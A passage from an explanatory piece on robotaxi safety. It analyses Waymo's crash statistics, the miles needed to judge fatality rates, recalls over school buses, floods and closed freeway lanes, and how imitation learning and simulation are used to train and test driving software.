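A count of 3 gives only a rough estimate of the long-run average. Three or fewer crashes would happen 2.5% of the time if the average for that many miles were 8.8, and three or more would happen equally often if it were 0.62. Dividing 8.8 and 0.62 by the 50 crashes expected in March gives 18% and 1%, so the reduction could have been anywhere from 82% to 99%. The company's 95% figure is therefore less precise than its 82% figure for all injuries.

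The interval doesn't account for other kinds of error. Waymo checks serious injuries against police reports, and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three such cases turned out to be serious, the count would double and the reduction would fall to 90%. On the other hand, Waymo doesn't correct the human rate for unreported crashes in this category, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

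The count also includes crashes that the robotaxi did nothing to cause. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) describes a July collision in which, by Waymo's account, another car hit a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo. Under Waymo's rules, the crash may well appear in the next edition. A fourth case would raise the count by a third but lower the reduction only from 95% to 93%.

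The airbag figures help with the problem of empty cars, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction is the same 82% as for injuries. The pattern across crash types is also consistent with the IIHS results. At intersections, where a robotaxi can avoid running a red light, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where 404 were expected. In front-to-rear collisions, where a robotaxi can do little about a driver coming up fast behind it, Waymo had 88 where 169 were expected, a reduction of only 48%.

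### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. If a fleet's true rate of fatal crashes is r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which drops to 5% when rn reaches about 3. Driving n miles without a fatal crash therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

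In the IIHS study, Waymo had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, which puts the upper limit on its fatal crash rate at 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million. Waymo's result is compatible with a rate almost three times the human one. Human drivers would also have had a one-in-three chance of covering 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

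*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to the whole country. At the US rate it used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show it was no worse than human drivers. The Governors Highway Safety Association now puts road deaths at more than 36,000 a year. Using the 2022 national total of roughly 3.2 trillion miles driven, the rate is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to around 270 million miles.

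Waymo reached about that distance in June, but the test requires a record with no deaths, and the company's three most serious crashes may include fatal ones. The national rate is also the wrong comparison for a robotaxi, because it includes rural highways and is based on people killed, while the IIHS figure is based on vehicles involved. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one vehicle involved in a crash per 100 miles. Robotaxi crashes are recorded per vehicle, so the human figure must be per vehicle too.

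Showing that a fleet is somewhat better than people takes far longer than showing that it is no worse. For an 80% chance of proving a 20% lower death rate with 95% confidence, the number of miles is approximately

0.8 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (0.2² × r) = 124 / r

Here r is the human death rate per mile, 0.8 is the fleet's rate relative to it, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard values for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the current US death rate, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles. Waymo drove 51 million miles in the three months to June, so this would take 54 years at that pace. If the fleet's death rate were half the human rate, 1.1 billion miles would be enough, which would take a little over five years.

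Waymo changes its software many times in such a period. Its figures combine every version, so the older miles are good evidence about the current version only if the changes did not make it less safe. Simulation gives quicker feedback. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These tests cover dangers that people are known to cause, but may miss mistakes that only a robotaxi would make.

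### The average driver or an attentive one

All these comparisons use human drivers as they are, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. That average is what a city needs to predict how robotaxis will affect its streets, because it describes the traffic they would replace. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober, attentive friend needs a stricter comparison, but nobody can calculate a crash rate for attentive driving because nobody records how many miles people drive while paying full attention. Teoh and colleagues consider both questions legitimate and caution that a crash rate below the human one doesn't by itself make a service safe.

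*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have more safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so better equipment explains little of the gap. Drivers of new cars also look at their phones, however, so the study doesn't show how Waymo compares with attentive drivers.

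For individual crashes, Waymo uses a model called NIEON, which represents a driver who is unimpaired and has "eyes on the conflict". The model estimates when such a driver would react to a danger and what would happen next. No real person is always that alert, so the standard is demanding, at least for reactions.

Waymo used a model of this kind to defend its car after a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. At about 8:30 in the morning, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near her school and hurried across the road from between two stopped vehicles. An empty Waymo coming the other way at 17 mph braked but hit her, and she had minor injuries.

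According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo said that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If the car and the human both brake at 7.5 metres per second squared, the human only has to start braking about 0.3 seconds later to hit her at 14 mph instead of 6. The claim is plausible, but it depends on the model behind it estimating human reaction time to within a few tenths of a second.

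The model also starts with the car already travelling at 17 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph covers the distance it would need to stop from √(17² − 6²), or 15.9 mph. By this rough calculation, a driver with the same reactions as the car but going 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl. The limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, or 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. A careful driver might have stayed at 15 mph with children getting out of cars nearby.

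NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, according to the document that opened the investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Many human drivers would not have. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, who directs a programme on autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, says that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more. The car may therefore have driven better than the average driver would, but still faster than a cautious driver would.

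The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. A November 2026 Reuters report on a separate inquiry into a recall, carried by The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions NHTSA's Santa Monica investigation but gives no outcome.

### Tesla, Zoox and other companies

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. General Motors' Cruise had 41 driverless crashes serious enough for the IIHS count, nearly all in 2023. That would be 8.2 crashes per million miles, twice the human rate, if its cars had driven 5 million miles, but half the human rate if they had driven 20 million. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in October 2023, after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

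Even without mileage data, the kinds of crash give a little information. IIHS judged that the robotaxi was or may have been the main contributor in 22% of Cruise's driverless crashes (9 crashes) and 16% of Waymo's (10 crashes), but these are too few to show a real difference. Jang's rear-end pattern still held for the other companies when he left Waymo out. Their robotaxis rear-ended another vehicle about 14 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended, but the confidence interval runs from 0 to 45.

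Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, had 10 crashes in the IIHS count. Those crashes don't show how Zoox's cars perform without a supervisor, because all the crashes that IIHS classed as driverless involved Waymo or Cruise. Tesla's count would be even harder to interpret. The driver-assistance system it sells to the public is Level 2, and its robotaxi service began in Austin only in June 2025, after the IIHS study period, with an employee in the passenger seat at first. Adding crashes from these supervised cars to those from driverless cars would mix two different kinds of driving.

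Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require every company to report its mileage by month and place, with separate totals for driverless and supervised driving. They also warn that reading every crash description by hand, as they did for 736 incidents, won't be practical as the fleets grow.

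## Robotaxis in rare situations: school buses, floods and closed lanes

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The cars hit nobody, so these incidents don't appear in any crash count. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo issued five recalls over mistakes in situations that make up a tiny part of driving. Its cars kept making much the same mistakes around school buses and closed freeway lanes after a software fix for each.

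### School buses

Drivers in Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until the children are clear. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains why its cars sometimes drove on too soon. The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car moved off.

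The first known case came on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus that still had its stop arm out. Waymo found this case through its own monitoring. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause. Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

By then, outsiders had noticed the problem too. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras, listed 19 violations. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that in one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

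Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports a complaint from the Austin district's lawyer that five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo sent a letter on 5 November reassuring the district about its software updates. Some of the five may have involved cars that didn't have the fix yet, because it didn't reach every car until 17 November. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, but they all had the new software already, so the recall didn't change how they drove. Waymo refused the district's request to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

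Education Week (2026) reports that the violations continued and that the district had counted 23 by January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one from 12 January. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote employee in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo.

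In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents the agency knew of had happened after Waymo said every car had the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no traffic tickets since March 2026, according to The Straits Times.

That is encouraging, but a citation requires a police officer or a camera, and the first known violation did not lead to a citation. Schools also close for the summer, so the cars meet fewer stopped buses then. A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars passed illegally, which requires knowing how many they met. NHTSA asked for that number for each car in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a violation would put the rate below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

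Human drivers also pass stopped buses often. Waymo's safety board considered figures on human violations before it decided on the recall. In a one-day survey in 2019 by the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services, about 131,000 school-bus drivers reported about 95,000 illegal passes, or roughly seven for every ten buses. But one bus may meet dozens of cars at a stop, and the survey doesn't show what share of drivers fail to stop, so it can't be used to tell whether Waymo's cars do better or worse than people.

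### Floods, closed lanes and police officers

The other four recalls came in 2026. Each covered many vehicles because the cars share their software and could all make the same mistake, though far fewer did.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Known events | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (December 2025) | 3,067 | Moved off before the bus had finished | 12 citations | New software |
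| Flooded roads (May 2026) | 3,791 | Slowed for deep water but did not stop | 1 described | Limits on where and when cars drive, then a fix |
| Construction zones (June 2026) | 3,871 | Drove into closed parts of freeways | 13 | New software and better closure data |
| Closed freeway lanes (November 2026) | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and kept going | 11 | No freeway driving until a fix is ready |
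| Hand-directed traffic (November 2026) | 4,488 | Moved off after an officer had signalled to stop | 1 crash | New software |

The flood recall followed an incident in San Antonio on 20 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep and drove on at reduced speed. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that floodwater then washed the car off the road. The car had therefore detected the danger but responded wrongly. That day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high flood risk. NHTSA (2026) told the company to amend its filing because the filing did not yet describe a permanent remedy. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

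NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents covered by the construction-zone recall. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway works. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo then stopped freeway driving, updated the software and began resuming it on 25 June.

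Eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo tightened the limits on its freeway driving on 6 November to keep cars out of such lanes, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's report on the filings. Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. None of the 11 incidents involved a collision or an injury.

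California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard". Besides the construction zones, the department cited a car that had tried to pass highway police while they were slowing traffic, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder to do so. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. It was still working on a fix at the end of November, and the ban will last until it shows the state that it has corrected the problem.

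In the hand-signal case in May, a car correctly stopped when a police officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. A crash report to NHTSA (2026), probably about the same collision, gives the Waymo's speed as 8 mph and lists no injuries. Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

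### Few crashes, one repeated error

A fleet can have an excellent crash record and still make the same dangerous mistake repeatedly. Suppose a robotaxi encounters a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, wrongly passes one bus in ten, and hits a child in one of every 1,000 wrong passes. These rates are invented, but over Waymo's 271 million miles they would mean about 27,000 buses, 2,700 violations and three injured children. Waymo's count of injury crashes would rise from 183 to 186, and the reduction compared with human drivers would still be 82%.

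Robotaxis are more likely than human drivers to repeat one another's mistakes because they share software. If one Waymo misreads the cones at a roadworks, others with the same software are likely to do so too, as the seven cars did in a single day in May. One update spread the school-bus error through most of the fleet, though a good fix spreads just as quickly.

A growing fleet also encounters rare situations more often. Waymo drove about 2 million miles a week in late 2025 and almost twice that by the spring of 2026. A situation that occurs once in 10 million miles therefore came up about every five weeks at first and about every two and a half weeks later.

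Engineers still have to find out that something went wrong. A crash is hard to miss, but when a car's software wrongly treats passing a school bus as allowed, the car passes smoothly, and its log may look like that of any other drive. The company then depends on staff reviewing the right stretch of video, or on a bus camera, a passenger or a journalist. Waymo's own monitoring caught the first known school-bus case, but 38 days passed between that case and the decision to install a fix.

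The January violation shows that feedback from people can also be wrong. The remote employee answered "No" while the bus's stop arms were out, which was in effect a wrong label. Waymo has not said whether it trains its software on such answers. If it does, it would need to check them first, because a mistaken answer would teach the cars to ignore an active bus.

The filings don't establish whether the cars failed because their training contained too few stopped buses, floods and closed lanes, though this is plausible. According to the school-bus filing, a change in prediction led the software to prioritise clearing the way over staying stopped. According to the construction-zone filing, the software had the wrong priorities, failed to recognise the zone, or both. Only the failure to recognise the zone suggests a lack of examples. The flood filing gives no cause. Waymo discloses too little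 about its training for outsiders to determine whether a lack of examples caused the failures.

### Learning to drive by imitation

One common way to train a driving program is imitation learning. Engineers record human drivers and train a network to predict the driver's next action from the sensor data. Every recorded moment supplies a label, so the program can learn without crashing, and feedback is far more plentiful than in a game like Montezuma's Revenge. But careful drivers seldom get into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from it.

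Suppose the network steers slightly too far left. The car is now in a position that the human drivers rarely reached, so the network's next action is more likely to be wrong, and the car may drift further. Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much this can cost in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let e be the chance of a mistake at each step while the car is still in familiar situations, and T the number of steps. In the worst case, the car never recovers from its first mistake. A mistake at the first step then spoils T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is at most

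eT + e(T − 1) + … + e = eT(T + 1)/2

The number of steps a car loses to uncorrected mistakes grows as eT², where e is the rate of mistakes per step and T is the number of steps in the drive. If the car recovered from every mistake immediately, it would lose only eT steps. With one mistake per 1,000 steps, a car on a 100-step drive loses about 5 steps without recovery and 0.1 with immediate recovery. Doubling the length of the drive raises these losses to about 20 and 0.2 steps.

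A method called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) gets closer to the lower figure by training the learner on its own mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) described it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*:

1. Train a first version on recordings of the expert.
2. Let that version drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those situations.
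4. Add these examples to the training data, retrain and repeat.

The loss then grows roughly as eT, where e is now measured in the situations the learner itself reaches. This holds as long as the learner can easily recover from a single mistake, which it can't do if the mistake leads straight to a collision. Steps 2 and 3 also require letting a half-trained program make mistakes, so on a real road a person has to be ready to take over.

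Waymo's published research found the same weakness. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) reported that simply imitating recorded driving was not enough to handle complex driving, even with 30 million examples. The researchers added artificial disturbances to the recordings, including some that led to collisions or took the car off the road. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) combined imitation with reinforcement learning and reduced failures in the hardest test scenes by more than 38%. Neither paper shows how Waymo trains its current software.

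Compounding error fits the construction-zone incidents best. Human drivers rarely end up between the cones at freeway speed, so recordings of their driving would seldom show how to leave safely. Waymo's remedy in June included making a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and letting remote staff do more to help. Both measures limit the harm from a mistake after the car has made it. The fit is only suggestive, and compounding error does not explain the school-bus violations, which had a different cause according to the filing.

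### Finding and rehearsing rare scenes

Once engineers know of one failure, they can search the fleet's logs for similar scenes and use them for training and tests. But if the software fails to recognise a closed lane, a search for scenes that it labelled "closed lane" won't find the failure. Records from outside the company, such as video from school buses or a road agency's list of planned closures, can help engineers find these failures because they don't depend on the software's labels.

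Engineers can also use a simulator to turn one scene into thousands. They might keep the stop arm out for longer, have a child step out from behind the bus or add a driver who passes illegally, then run the new software on every version. Waymo installed its school-bus fix only after what it described in its filing as successful validation, but most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after the fix was installed. The tests may have left out the conditions in which the cars still failed, and the later incidents may also have had other causes, such as the remote employee's answer.

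Most simulated driving is as uneventful as real driving. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to speed up the testing of a self-driving car by training the other cars in the simulation to make dangerous moves at critical moments. They cut the uneventful stretches out of the training data and joined up the critical moments, so the network learned only from steps that could affect safety. The method did not train the self-driving car itself.

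Feng and colleagues' method makes dangerous moves more common in simulation than on the road. This alone would exaggerate the crash rate, so the method gives each crash a smaller weight, much as off-policy evaluation reweights patients. Suppose a car crashes once in a million ordinary trips. Engineers would need about 100 million trips to see 100 crashes. If the dangerous move that causes them happens 1,000 times as often in the simulation, 100,000 trips are enough. Each crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash, and the estimate is still one in a million. Feng and colleagues report that their method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster in trials with a real car on a test track and simulated traffic.

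The method works best for dangers that appear in ordinary traffic data, such as another car cutting in. It can't be expected to generate a scenario in which a police officer disappears behind a truck. If a test counts only crashes, a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone would also get a perfect score, so engineers have to define that as a failure themselves.

### Written rules and restricted areas

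Engineers don't need thousands of examples to write a rule that a car must stay stopped while a school bus's lights flash or its stop arm is out. But the car still has to recognise the lights and the arm, and the rule has to take priority over others. Waymo's cars passed the stop arm because they were following a sensible instruction not to block buses. The fix gave priority to staying stopped. The hand-signal crash exposed another gap, because a rule to obey the officer also has to apply when the officer is out of sight.

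The most reliable remedy is to keep the car out of these situations. A company can do this by restricting the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it allows its cars to drive themselves. It can exclude freeways, heavy rain or particular roads. Waymo could impose its flood limits on the day of the incident, long before it had a permanent fix.

A narrow restriction works only if Waymo knows where the danger is, which may be why three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, three days after the company tightened its limits. Excluding all freeways avoids this difficulty but limits the service more. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said the loss of freeways is a real problem for airport trips, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

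The cars also stop gathering driverless experience of the situations they need to learn to handle, just as a lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. Waymo is therefore still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. Whenever one of them takes over, the recording shows what a person did in a situation the software had led to. If Waymo trains on these recordings, it is using the kind of example DAgger requires.

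### Are people better with the unfamiliar?

Critics often say that people handle unfamiliar situations better than robotaxis do. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, contrasts a human driver who correctly interpreted an unfamiliar police traffic break with the Waymo that tried to pass one. Riggs, the University of San Francisco professor, told a television station that automated cars often "can't understand context". The hand-signal crash supports him, because most people would remember that an officer had told them to wait, even after a truck blocked their view of the officer.

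The critics are probably right that people understand strange scenes better than robotaxis do, but people don't necessarily drive through them more safely. Five vehicles besides the Waymo passed the stopped bus in Austin on 12 January. The US National Weather Service says that more than half of flood drownings happen when someone drives into dangerous water. Many of these drivers presumably understood the scene and took the risk anyway.

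The available examples can't show whether robotaxis handle these situations better or worse than human drivers, because a robotaxi's mistake is much more likely to make the news. School buses would allow a proper comparison, since the same cameras film both kinds of driver. The cameras in Austin record vehicles that fail to stop, but someone would also have to count the vehicles that do stop to compare the two failure rates.
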